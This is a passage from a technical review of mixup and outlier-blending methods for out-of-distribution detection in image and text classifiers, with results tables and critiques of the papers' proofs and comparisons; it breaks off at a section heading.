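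Adding the ID blends and the plain outliers as separate loss terms, in an attempt to get both benefits, lowered accuracy by up to 10%. In the worst cases, it also flagged fewer novelties than ordinary training, by 10 points for coarse novelties and 20 for fine-grained ones. The paper attributes this to a form of manifold intrusion, in which some outliers have features like those of ID blends but are assigned a uniform target instead of a two-class one.

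### diverseMix: blending outliers with each other

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, start from a different weakness. A collection of outliers covers only some of the things that could turn up, and a detector may fit that collection too closely. They bound the detector's error on future inputs by a sum:

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity terms + constant

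The argument depends on the shift error, which is defined over all the detectors that do as well as possible on the training images and the collected outliers. It is the largest share of future inputs on which any of these detectors disagrees with an ideal one. If every outlier is a vehicle, these detectors include some that flag vehicles and accept flowers. Adding flowers to the outliers rules those out, so the shift error either stays the same or falls.

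The upper bound on the error is therefore no higher with a wider range of outliers than with a narrower one. Reducing this upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, and the proof also assumes that the training error and the reducible error are small in both cases.

To apply the result to mixup, Yao and colleagues assume that a sufficiently even blend of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class. They conclude that blending adds new content to the collection, and therefore that the bound applies.

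The assumption is reasonable for most pairs of photographs. A half-and-half blend of a chair and a bridge looks like a double exposure and is not a good example of either. But the conclusion also requires that the blend differ from every other class of outlier, which the proof assumes without justification, and that it not resemble a known class. Manifold intrusion between handwritten digits can break both conditions. If a blend of two outlier digits looks like a known class, training makes the network uncertain about inputs it should accept.

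Even where the blends are new, they may not help. The inputs a classifier receives in use rarely look like two overlaid images, and the bound improves in a useful way only if the blends rule out detectors that would fail on real inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

The method itself goes beyond plain mixup in how it picks the weights. For outliers i and j with current OOD scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ (higher meaning more ID-like), it computes

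sᵢ = exp(Sᵢ/T) / (exp(Sᵢ/T) + exp(Sⱼ/T)), and sⱼ = 1 − sᵢ

and draws λ, the weight on outlier i, from Beta(αsᵢ, αsⱼ). The average of λ is sᵢ, so the outlier that the network still mistakes for an ID image tends to dominate the blend. With scores of 10 and 0, T = 10 and α = 4, it gets 73% of the weight on average.

Yao and colleagues tested diverseMix on CIFAR, with shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers and six OOD sets, none of them near-OOD. Plain outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 9.66% on CIFAR-10 and 19.54% on CIFAR-100. The strongest earlier method, POEM, which improves how training samples the outliers, had 2.54% and 15.14%, and diverseMix had 1.92% and 8.51%. However, diverseMix used an energy-based loss here, so part of its lead over plain outlier exposure does not come from mixing. An ablation in the paper's appendix gives a closer comparison.

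| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43 | 98.80 | 16.30 | 96.87 |
| Random color changes | 4.34 | 99.04 | 14.47 | 97.02 |
| CutMix | 6.38 | 98.65 | 17.07 | 96.87 |
| Mixup | 4.00 | 99.02 | 12.56 | 97.42 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 99.42 | 8.51 | 98.24 |

Compared with training on the unmodified outliers, diverseMix cut FPR95 by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by nearly half on CIFAR-100. Plain mixup achieved less than half of each reduction.

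The other rows give little support to the idea that new content is the reason. Changing a picture's colors doesn't change its content, yet it nearly matched mixup on CIFAR-10. CutMix, which combines the content of two outliers, did slightly worse than no treatment. The color result is uncertain, because a table in the main text gives much worse figures for it, with an FPR95 of 8.83% on CIFAR-10 and 24.36% on CIFAR-100.

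The choice of weights matters more, and the results are sensitive to it. At T = 1, FPR95 rose back to 5.43% and 15.62%, about the same as without mixing. At that setting, a score difference of 5 gives one outlier more than 99% of the weight on average, so the method mostly picks the harder outlier and hardly blends. This suggests that blending contributes something. The comparison with plain mixup also doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the weights, because plain mixup drew from Beta(4, 4), while diverseMix draws from the wider Beta(2, 2) when two outliers have equal scores.

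On ImageNet-200, Yao and colleagues used the same loss for diverseMix as for outlier exposure, which makes the comparison direct. The outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes.

| Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 82.75 | 70.35 | 88.81 | 54.51 |
| Outlier exposure | 86.86 | 59.12 | 90.51 | 54.95 |
| MixOE | 83.42 | 68.43 | 90.62 | 50.51 |
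| diverseMix | 86.36 | 59.81 | 91.35 | 48.58 |

Here diverseMix helped with far-OOD inputs but was slightly worse than plain outlier exposure on near-OOD ones. Mixing outliers with each other makes the collection more varied, but it isn't designed to bring the outliers closer to the known classes.

### Mixing logits instead of images

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep MixOE's targets but change what they mix. They run the ID image and the outlier through the network separately and blend the two lists of logits:

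z̃ = λ z(x) + (1 − λ) z(x′)

The loss then compares MixOE's target ỹ with the probabilities from z̃, the blend of the network's logits for the two original images. An optional consistency term adds the distance ‖z̃ − z(x̃)‖, which penalizes the network if z̃ differs from z(x̃), its logits for the blended image.

The table gives the results at α = 1, in percent. Each cell shows AUROC, FPR95 and classification accuracy.

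| Training | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 99.32 / 3.50 / 84.88 | 99.45 / 1.22 / 88.72 | 99.54 / 1.43 / 88.54 |
| MixOE with consistency | 99.82 / 0.37 / 79.63 | 99.94 / 0.52 / 89.24 | 99.43 / 1.56 / 87.63 |
| Logit mixing | 97.57 / 12.75 / 82.75 | 98.47 / 5.90 / 85.76 | 99.20 / 3.52 / 89.06 |
| Logit mixing with consistency | 99.84 / 0.83 / 81.50 | 99.98 / 0.00 / 89.24 | 99.53 / 1.04 / 87.63 |

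Logit mixing alone detected OOD inputs less well than MixOE on all three datasets. One reason may be that the network never processes a blended image, so training covers the region between the known classes and the outliers no better than plain outlier exposure does.

Logit mixing may also shrink the ID logits. Suppose there are three classes, the outlier's logits are all equal, and λ = 0.5. To match the target (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), the top blended logit must exceed the others by log 4, so the ID image's own top logit must exceed its others by twice that, or log 16. The ID image's confidence is then 89%, while the target for its clean label is 100%. The mixed loss term therefore limits confidence on clean images, much as softened labels do in ordinary mixup.

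The consistency term reintroduces blended images and accounts for most of the improvement. With this term, ordinary MixOE detected OOD inputs on birds and aircraft about as well as logit mixing, so there is little reason to mix logits. The term also reduced accuracy on birds, by 5.3 points for MixOE and by 7 points at α = 10. Shinohara and colleagues observe that it pulls all the logits toward zero, including those that distinguish one species from another.

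The absolute figures should be treated with caution because they are much higher than those in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* for nominally the same fine-grained task. There, MixOE's AUROC on unseen classes was between 78% and 90% for these three datasets. An AUROC above 99% is closer to the results for coarse novelties. Shinohara and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, but their accuracies may help explain it. The accuracies fit evaluation sets of exactly 800, 576 and 768 images, which are close in size to the earlier paper's validation sets (809, 604 and 798 images in the first split) and far smaller than its test sets of 3,000 or more. In that paper, the OOD validation images came from the same collection as the training outliers. If Shinohara and colleagues used such images, their test measured how well the network recognizes more images from the collection that supplied its training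 outliers.

### When each class has only a few examples

*HyperMix* (Mehta, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to classifiers that must learn five new classes from five or ten images each. Training consists of many small practice tasks, each using a few classes from a larger labeled set. The classes left out of a task supply its outliers, so none have to be collected separately. HyperMix blends these outliers with the task's own images, using MixOE's targets. A second network generates the classifier's weights from example images, and HyperMix applies mixup to those images too.

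With five examples per class, AUROC on a few-example version of CIFAR-100 was 78.38% for the MSP alone, 81.68% for outlier exposure with the same left-out classes, and 82.43% for HyperMix. On MiniImageNet, a 100-class set, the figures were 72.70%, 73.81% and 75.03%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from the choice of outliers, and mixing added less than a point. The outliers also matched the OOD test images unusually well, because those images came from other classes of the same dataset.

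### How closely the outliers have to match

All these methods assume that the collected outliers resemble the OOD inputs the classifier will later receive. The resemblance does not have to be close when those inputs differ greatly from the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers with everyday photographs as outliers, and it then detected emojis and letters from street signs. But when they made outliers by adding noise to images, the network memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before.

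*Mixture Outlier Exposure* deliberately tested outliers that differed in subject from the training images by removing every related picture from the outlier set. Outlier exposure still caught 93% or more of the coarse novelties but did not help detect unseen species and models. Mixing training images with these outliers improved detection of those slightly.

The result was reversed on ImageNet-200, where plain outlier exposure beat MixOE on near-OOD inputs by 3.4 points of AUROC. The outliers there came from the same source as the ID images and included many similar objects, so they probably already covered the region near the known classes. Diluting them with ID content, and raising the target confidence to match, then likely weakened a useful signal. MixOE also trailed outlier exposure on CIFAR, with an AUROC of 92.93% against 94.93% on CIFAR-100. So far, MixOE has done better only on fine-grained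 tasks with outliers from a different source.

When Yao and colleagues cut the number of outliers to a tenth but kept all 1,000 classes, the results changed little. Keeping that smaller number and cutting the classes to 100 made every method clearly worse, although diverseMix still performed best. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain more from collecting more kinds of outlier than from collecting more pictures of each kind. Neither this experiment nor the MixOE paper compares the same classifier trained with closely matched and with poorly matched outliers, which would directly measure how much the results depend on the match.

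A uniform target is a problem for close outliers because it treats them as equally unlike every known class. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school bus shown to a network that knows cats, dogs and trucks. It replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a learned constant T. If the logits are (0, 0, 4) and T = 4, the target is 58% truck and 21% for each animal. Compared with outlier exposure, this lowered FPR95 for ImageNet-200 by 2.0 points on near-OOD inputs and 2.1 on far-OOD inputs. For CIFAR-100, the reductions were 0.6 and 9.1 points. The same criticism applies to MixOE, whose targets also move toward the uniform distribution.

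In many applications, nobody can collect close outliers in advance. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions of the task, and that accommodating varied outliers can reduce accuracy. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors for plant diseases, includes a network with an extra output trained on labeled outliers. It treats this network's performance as a rough upper limit, because knowing the OOD inputs at training time is "a strong but operationally demanding assumption".

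## Making artificial outliers from training images alone

A developer who has no outliers can make some by blending training images. The developer then trains the classifier to treat the blends as unfamiliar, assuming that an image made from several classes belongs to none of them. In the two main tests, this method raised average AUROC by about 3 to 11 points and reduced accuracy only slightly. However, in one of those tests, detection by a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved on one of the three sets of scene photographs, and some blends look like real examples of a known class.

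### Two targets for the same blend

Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and a cat image and a dog image are blended equally. Ordinary mixup labels the blend (0.5, 0.5, 0), which trains the network to give each animal half the probability and truck none. When the same blend is used as an artificial outlier, its target is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as in outlier exposure. AugRevise falls between the two, since it keeps the two-class label but lowers the blend's logits.

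The average label gets closer to the uniform target as more images go into the blend. Blending one image from each of ten classes gives an average label of 10% for every class, which is the uniform target. Ten images drawn at random come fairly close, with the most common class usually at 20% or 30%. With 100 classes, the average label for ten images stays far from uniform because at least 90 classes are at zero.

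### Teaching the classifier what a blend is not

Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, fine-tune a trained classifier on blends of many images. Their "cross-class vicinity" of a training image consists of its averages with other randomly chosen images. The method works as follows:

1. Average the pixels of M training images, x̃ = (x₁ + … + x_M)/M. The default is M = 10.
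2. Pick one of the M labels at random and call it c. This is a "complementary label", a class to which the blend supposedly does not belong.
3. Minimize −log f_y(x) − log(1 − f_c(x̃)), where f_k is the network's probability for class k and x is a clean image with label y.

Suppose the network gives a blend probabilities of 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% truck, and the rejected label is cat. The push on the three logits is −0.8, +0.6 and +0.2. This step makes "dog" more likely, even if the blend contains a dog. The method works toward low confidence only over many steps. If the network cannot identify the classes in a blend, each class is equally likely to be the rejected one, and the average loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal.

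Zhao and colleagues derive this loss from mutual information, which measures how much an image reveals about its label. They want mutual information to be high for real images and low for blends, and they derive the second term of the loss from an upper bound on its value for blends. With ten equally common classes, that bound is never below 10, but mutual information cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3. Minimizing the bound therefore does not guarantee low mutual information, so the case for the loss depends on experiments.

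They also state a theorem that a blend of up to 1,000 random images will very probably leave out at least one class. The proof considers the ways to divide the images among classes, ignoring which classes they are, and treats each way as equally likely. For ten images and ten classes there are 42 ways, so the proof assigns a probability of 1/42 to all ten images coming from one class. If the classes are equally common, the true probability is one in a billion.

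M random draws from ten equally common classes include all ten with probability 0.04% at M = 10, 21% at M = 20, 63% at M = 30 and more than 99.9% at M = 100. The theorem therefore fails for ten classes long before M reaches 1,000, although it holds at the default of M = 10. The error matters little in practice, because a blend that contains every class is still a reasonable outlier. In the experiments, AUROC rose as M increased from 1 to 20, with smaller gains as M approached 20.

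The next table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-18 networks with the MSP, averaged over eight OOD sets, including birds, dogs, flowers and textures. The test uses a ten-class version of Mini-ImageNet.

| ID data | Ordinary | Ordinary mixup | Blends as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| SVHN | 92.7 | 92.9 | 95.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 75.1 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning on the blends also improved detection with five other scores, including energy and ODIN, with gains of 2.6 to 5.8 points across all six. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the method reached 89.8% on CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD, and 98.2% on SVHN. Ordinary mixup reached 84.4% and 92.7%. The next-best method on CIFAR-100, which uses contrastive learning, was half a point behind.

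The method also beat outlier exposure, but that comparison is weak because Zhao and colleagues used noisy copies of training images for outlier exposure instead of real outliers. Such noise had already failed to help in the original work on outlier exposure.

In ablations on CIFAR-10, replacing the blends with Gaussian noise made detection worse, and replacing them with rotated training images made it worse still. Keeping the blends but giving them other labels, such as ordinary or smoothed class labels, lowered detection performance by only about one point. So much of the benefit seems to come from training on the blends, and less from rejecting their classes.

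### One extra epoch with a uniform target

Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments*, use a simpler recipe called Multiple Input Mixup. It blends 5 to 10 training images, randomly changes the colors of the result, rotates it by up to 90 degrees and shifts it by up to 20%. The network then trains for one epoch, at a very low learning rate of 0.0001, on clean images with their usual labels and blends labeled with the uniform target. The finished detector uses the MSP.

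The color changes may matter more than they seem to. An average of ten unrelated images has about a third of the contrast of a single image, so a network could learn to reject blends simply because they look gray. Random changes in contrast make that cue less reliable. Choi and Na report that the alterations after blending help significantly, but they give no figures for the method without them.

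The table gives AUROC in percent for a WideResNet before and after the extra epoch.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | CIFAR-100: before | CIFAR-100: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 94.59 | 98.73 | 86.32 | 96.67 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 88.03 | 96.49 | 74.64 | 91.71 |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.48 | 99.52 | 85.58 | 96.73 |
| LSUN, resized | 91.07 | 97.52 | 75.37 | 91.49 |
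| SVHN | 91.91 | 97.26 | 71.37 | 79.36 |
| Textures | 88.51 | 96.27 | 73.56 | 86.03 |
| Places365 | 88.24 | 91.05 | 73.91 | 74.09 |
| Average | 91.26 | 96.69 | 77.25 | 88.01 |

These are large gains for one epoch of training. Classification accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.95% to 74.41% on CIFAR-100. Detection improved unevenly. The CIFAR-100 network gained about 17 points on resized Tiny ImageNet but only 0.2 on Places365, where a variant of the Mahalanobis score reached 78.59% without extra training. The seven test sets don't include the near-OOD case of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

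Choi and Na also compare their method with outlier exposure, which scored higher on CIFAR-10 (98.18% against 96.95%) but much lower on CIFAR-100 (71.84% against 88.01%). The CIFAR-100 result is suspicious because outlier exposure scored below the network's starting point of 77.25%, although it clearly helped in the original experiments. Blends come close to collected outliers on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-100 comparison needs repeating.

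### Blends for choosing a score

Artificial outliers can also help a developer to design a score for a network that stays fixed. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, noticed that the largest logit is not the only useful one. If the logits are sorted, the 190th largest may separate ID from OOD images as well as the largest does, but the useful positions differ between networks. Their method, ATLI, finds them in three steps:

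1. Blend pairs of training images from different classes with λ fixed at 0.5. Add an equal number of artificial feature vectors, which are described below.
2. For each position in the sorted list, measure how well that logit separates real training images from the artificial outliers. Keep the best 10% of positions.
3. Give each kept logit a plus sign if it is higher on average for training images, and a minus sign if it is lower.

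The score is the largest logit plus the signed average of the kept logits, after rescaling each position to a common mean and spread. The blends need no labels because no network trains on them.

Shijo and colleagues say that blends alone do not cover enough of the space because they stay inside the region that the training images span. The extra feature vectors are meant to lie outside that region and come from the low-probability outer parts of a single Gaussian distribution fitted to the features of all training images. The table gives averages in percent over six ImageNet classifiers and six OOD sets.

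| Artificial outliers used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (largest logit only) | 81.89 | 54.51 |
| Half-and-half blends | 86.36 | 49.79 |
| Gaussian features | 77.18 | 59.33 |
| Both | 86.86 | 47.78 |

Blends alone accounted for 4.7 points of the 6.7-point drop in FPR95. Gaussian features alone made detection worse on average, and for a variant of ResNet-50 they left AUROC at 51.43%, close to random guessing. Adding them to the blends still helped some networks, lowering FPR95 from 48.94% to 44.27% for EfficientNetV2.

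The blends sometimes led to poor choices. For the small network MobileNetV3, adaptive selection gave an FPR95 of 65.40%, while always using positions 10 to 80 gave 60.84%. However, Shijo and colleagues chose that fixed range after looking at results on real OOD images, which a developer would not normally have. Across all six networks, the adaptive version was 2.4 points better than the fixed one, and it could be set up with as few as 1,000 training images.

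### When a blend looks like a real example

All these methods depend on blends being unlike the known classes, but a blend can resemble a real example, a problem called manifold intrusion. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) introduced the term in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* and illustrated it with handwritten digits. A half-and-half blend of a 1 and a 5 can look like an 8, but mixup labels it half "1" and half "5".

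They prove that such a case makes mixup's goal impossible to reach. Mixup asks for a classifier f that satisfies

f(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

If a blended image is itself a valid image, its correct output is a single class, but its mixup label divides the probability between two classes. A classifier cannot match both, so training compromises and fits the real data less well. Guo and colleagues propose AdaMixUp, which trains a second network to choose mixing weights that avoid this conflict.

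Intrusion can occur even when both blended images come from the same class. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three points on a line. The points at −1 and +1 belong to class A, and the point at 0 belongs to class B. The midpoint of the two A points is labelled A, but it lands on the B point. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) addresses the same problem by giving less weight to blends of images that are far apart.

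Intrusion is also a problem for artificial outliers, because giving a uniform target to a blend that looks like an 8 trains the network to be less confident about real 8s. This may be why blending many images works better. Zhao and colleagues found that averages of five images still looked like in-distribution (ID) images, whereas averages of ten or more looked clearly different. They warn that training a network to reject the five-image averages narrows the gap in confidence between ID and OOD inputs.

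It is less clear how often intrusion happens. Sohn and colleagues tested 38 small tabular datasets with at most 20 input variables. Removing every blend whose nearest real example belonged to a third class improved accuracy on 24 of them. This is weak evidence that intrusion does harm, since a fair coin tossed 38 times gives at least 24 heads about 7% of the time.

For photographs, *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the squared distance from each blend's features to the nearest real example of any other class. On CIFAR-100, the average was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five kinds of mixing, including ordinary mixup. The paper suggests that real images fill so little of the feature space that blends nearly always land in the empty parts. That is plausible, but a few blends could still land close to another class without changing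 the average much, and the paper doesn't give the distance between real images of different classes for comparison. Intrusion is probably a greater danger for digits and small tables than for varied photographs.

### How unfamiliar blends are to a network

Even without intrusion, a network's outputs on blends may not differ much from its outputs on training images. *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2022) uses a small vision transformer to measure how far 11 image alterations move pictures away from the training data. The first measure is the network's average loss on altered images divided by its loss on the originals. The second is the AUROC of the MSP when the altered images are treated as OOD. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

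| Alteration | Loss ratio | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 382 | 60 |
| Flipping | 3,318 | 69 |
| Gaussian noise | 3,468 | 75 |
| Mixup | 21,286 | 76 |
| Swapping halves of the image | 7,987 | 82 |
| Rotation | 8,371 | 90 |
| Adversarial changes (one-step attack) | 36,977 | 97 |

Mixup is far more extreme than anything except the adversarial changes when measured by loss ratio, but its AUROC makes it about as unusual as noise and much less unusual than rotation. As the blending got heavier, with α rising from 0.1 to 1, the loss ratio fell from 23,242 to 19,799 while the AUROC rose from 72% to 79%.

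AUROC is a better guide here than the loss, because the loss depends on the label as well as the image. A confident prediction that conflicts with the label gives a large loss even if the image looks ordinary. An AUROC of 76% means that the network was already less confident about the blend than the original in roughly three quarters of pairs, so two-image blends are at best moderately unfamiliar to it.

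Azizmalayeri and Rohban conclude that training for open-set recognition should avoid mixup because it teaches the network to accept images from outside the training distribution. Their comparison of training recipes supports this for rotation and flipping but does not include mixup on its own, so the conclusion about mixup relies on the measurements in the table.

### Adjusting the blend to each class

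*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic-β Mixup, which is motivated by a similar worry. The method fine-tunes DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, on ordinary blends with two-class labels, and does not make outliers. It assumes that heavy blends can blur the boundary between ID and OOD images for classes the model already represents well.

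The method draws λ, the main image's weight in the blend, from Beta(σ, σ), with σ = 1 − w × s, where s is the class's validation accuracy and w is a constant. If λ is below 0.5, the method replaces it with 1 − λ, so the main image always has at least half the weight. With w = 1, a class at 80% accuracy has σ = 0.2 and gets mostly light blends, while a class at 10% has σ = 0.9 and gets many heavier ones. An extra penalty keeps the feature vectors from growing longer.

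The next table shows FPR95, averaged over four OOD sets, with ImageNet as the ID data and KNN as the score.

| Version | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning | 29.27 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.34 |
| Dynamic-β Mixup without the length penalty | 30.43 |
| Mixup with the penalty but a fixed distribution | 24.96 |
| Dynamic-β Mixup | 23.85 |
| Dynamic-β Mixup with a mixture of experts | 17.01 |

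The best result, 17.01%, uses a mixture of experts, which replaces the model's last block with several copies that each specialize in a group of classes. The dynamic distribution improved the result by about one point, from 24.96% to 23.85%. Removing the length penalty had a much larger effect, making the result worse than with no fine-tuning.

This finding conflicts with the ResNet-50 study by Krumpl and colleagues, where mixup made feature vectors shorter. It is also surprising because the usual KNN score does not depend on vector length. The growth in vector length probably accompanies some other change in the features, and the penalty limits that change too.

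### Blended sentences as unknown requests

Text classifiers face the same problem when a user asks for something the system cannot do. For example, a banking assistant that recognizes requests to block a card or check a balance might be asked about the weather. *Learning to Classify Open Intent via Soft Labeling and Manifold Mixup* (2022) frames the task as classification with K known intents and one extra class, K + 1, for everything else. The extra class has no real training examples, so several methods create artificial ones by blending examples of known intents.

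Words cannot be averaged like pixels, so these methods average the feature vectors of two sentences. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) takes vectors hₐ and h_b from different intents and forms

h = θh_b + (1 − θ)hₐ

as an example of an unknown request. It also adds real sentences from unrelated sources. Both helped, but the blends were much more effective. They are hard outliers that resemble known requests, whereas an unrelated sentence is easy to reject.

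Later papers vary this method. *SNOiC* (2023) adds random noise to the blended features. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) varies θ to produce hard, medium and easy outliers. *DROID* (2025) draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and its results were most stable with about 500 blends and 500 unrelated sentences per epoch.

Drawing θ evenly across its range gives one sentence more than 90% of the weight in a fifth of the blends, so the network learns to treat blends very close to a known request as unknown. Restricting θ to the middle of its range would avoid this, but even half-and-half blends may not be safe to label as unknown.

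*inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made such blends readable by training a small adaptor network. The network converts blended sentence features into an input for an existing language model, which then writes them out as text. In a set of questions sorted by type of answer, an equal blend of a request to describe the Milky Way and a question about the year of Mercury's discovery produced "What is the name of this planet?", which belongs to a third class, questions about entities. Such intrusion was more common near equal weights, but also occurred when one sentence had 90% of the weight.

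These examples may exaggerate the problem. The adaptor is tuned so that the language model produces fluent questions, and almost any fluent question fits one of the classes in that set. Even a blend from the empty space between classes would therefore come out as a readable question with a definite type. To address this, Kong and colleagues have the language model relabel each reconstructed sentence. Relabeling could also remove blends that read as known requests before a detector learns to reject them.

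## Mixing at test time to probe an input

A detector can also mix the input under test with known examples and measure how the prediction changes, on the theory that confidence drops more easily when the input is unfamiliar. MixDiff does this to find new classes, and Domain Interpolation Sensitivity does it to find familiar classes in a new style. Neither method retrains the classifier. In image tests, both raised average AUROC by less than two points over their baseline scores, and nobody appears to have tested either one on both new classes and new styles.

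### How MixDiff compares two changes

In the bus example from *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, the test image actually shows a train, and the image blended into it shows a camel. MixDiff compares the drop in confidence with the drop for real buses in five steps:

1. Run the test image through the classifier and note the predicted class, here "bus".
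2. Take M labeled reference images of that class and N auxiliary images, which can show anything.
3. Blend the test image with every auxiliary image at R fixed weights. Blend each reference image with the same auxiliary images at the same weights.
4. For each auxiliary image and weight, compute an uncertainty score s from the output on the blended test image. Average the outputs on the M blended reference images and compute the same score, s*, from that average.
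5. Average s − s* over all auxiliary images and weights. Multiply the result by a constant γ and add it to the uncertainty score of the unblended test image.

The uncertainty score can be any score computed from the output, with its sign set so that higher means more OOD-like. Suppose it is the negative MSP, and the classifier gives both the train and a real bus an MSP of 0.95. After blending with the camel, the train's MSP is 0.55 and the reference buses' MSP is 0.80, a difference of 0.25. With a chair as the auxiliary image, the values are 0.60 and 0.75, a difference of 0.15. The average difference is 0.20, so with γ = 2 the train's final score is −0.95 + 0.40 = −0.55. If the real bus differs from the reference buses by only 0.01 on average, its final score is −0.93, so the combined score separates the two images even though their original MSPs are equal.

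MixDiff's improvement depends on the comparison with reference images. Over five image tests, the entropy score had an average AUROC of 89.1% alone and 89.9% with MixDiff. The average was 89.0% when MixDiff used no reference images or took them from random classes.

### Which overconfident inputs the theory covers

The theory behind MixDiff concerns OOD inputs that a classifier labels more confidently than a real member of the predicted class. It assumes a two-class linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the class and whose absolute value gives the confidence. Let x_t be the OOD test image and x_m a reference image from the predicted class, with 0 < f(x_m) < f(x_t). The MSP and the entropy then both rank x_t as more familiar than x_m. The theorem states that some auxiliary image reverses this order.

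The published proof uses an approximation that is most accurate for light blends, but the exact calculation is short. Blending with an auxiliary image a gives the outputs

λf(x_t) + (1 − λ)f(a) and λf(x_m) + (1 − λ)f(a)

With f(x_t) = 2, f(x_m) = 1, f(a) = −4 and λ = 0.5, the outputs for the two blends are −1 and −1.5. The model now assigns both blends to the other class, with confidences of 73% and 82%, so its confidence is now lower for the OOD image than for the reference image. If the auxiliary image belongs to the same class as the other two, both outputs stay positive and the order does not change.

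This guarantees only that one helpful auxiliary image exists, whereas MixDiff averages over many. An ID image with f(x) = 2 would also give −1 after blending, so in this model MixDiff cannot distinguish it from the OOD image. If MixDiff can separate equally confident images, it must be because of something the model omits, such as a nonlinear network or the outputs for additional classes.

The theorem covers even fewer cases for the maximum logit score (MLS). The auxiliary image cancels out of the comparison, leaving λ(f(x_m) − f(x_t)), which is negative whenever the model is more confident on the OOD image than on the reference image. The paper's proof for MLS therefore assumes that the model is less confident on the OOD image, a case that MLS already ranks correctly without mixing.

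### Results at different levels of access

MixDiff is meant for people who use a model over the internet and cannot see inside it. In the image tests, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified each image by comparing it with a short caption for every known class. Each test treated some classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet as known and others as new. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the five tests.

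| Score | What the user must see | Alone | With MixDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| Entropy | Probabilities | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MLS | Logits | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Energy | Logits | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Entropy, blending features instead of images | Final features | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| No score available | Predicted class only | 49.8 (guessing) | 63.2 |

When only the predicted class is available, MixDiff compares the class predicted for each blended test image with the classes predicted for reference images blended in the same way. The smaller the share of reference images that get the same class, the more OOD-like the test image. MixDiff's AUROC of 63.2% in this setting is poor, but ordinary scores cannot be computed from the predicted class alone.

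The row for blended features shows that averaging the final features of two images gave as large a gain as blending the images themselves. This raises a question about MixDiff's premise that it works because misleading details in an image are fragile. CLIP computes its logits almost linearly from those features, so averaging them adds little information beyond the two images' logits. Part of MixDiff's benefit may therefore come from making better use of the logits, especially those of the classes that the MSP ignores.

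The gains are also less consistent when measured by FPR95, which the paper computes with OOD as the positive class. On the CIFAR-100 test, MixDiff lowered FPR95 from 58.8% to 58.4% for entropy but raised it from 62.3% to 62.5% for MLS and from 65.4% to 65.9% for energy. Using a larger version of CLIP helped more than adding MixDiff. Entropy alone reached an average AUROC of 93.4% with the larger version, well above the smaller version with MixDiff.

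MixDiff helped most when the classifier was often wrong about ID images. It raised AUROC from 85.70% to 89.09% when the classifier misclassified a quarter of them, and from 65.24% to 72.06% when it misclassified all of them. This is surprising because the reference images for a misclassified input come from the wrong class. A cat mistaken for a dog is compared with dogs, which should make it look out-of-distribution. The paper's broader premise that all misclassified inputs are sensitive to blending does not explain why the ID images would instead look more in-distribution.

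For text, MixDiff joins two sentences end to end, and the network combines them. There is no mixing weight, but the auxiliary sentence can go before or after the one under test. On four collections of user requests, with a BERT language model as the classifier, MixDiff raised average AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for each of four scores. With the entropy score, for example, AUROC rose from 89.44% to 89.87%. Joining sentences also makes the input longer, so the method can't be used on texts that already fill the model's input.

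### What MixDiff costs

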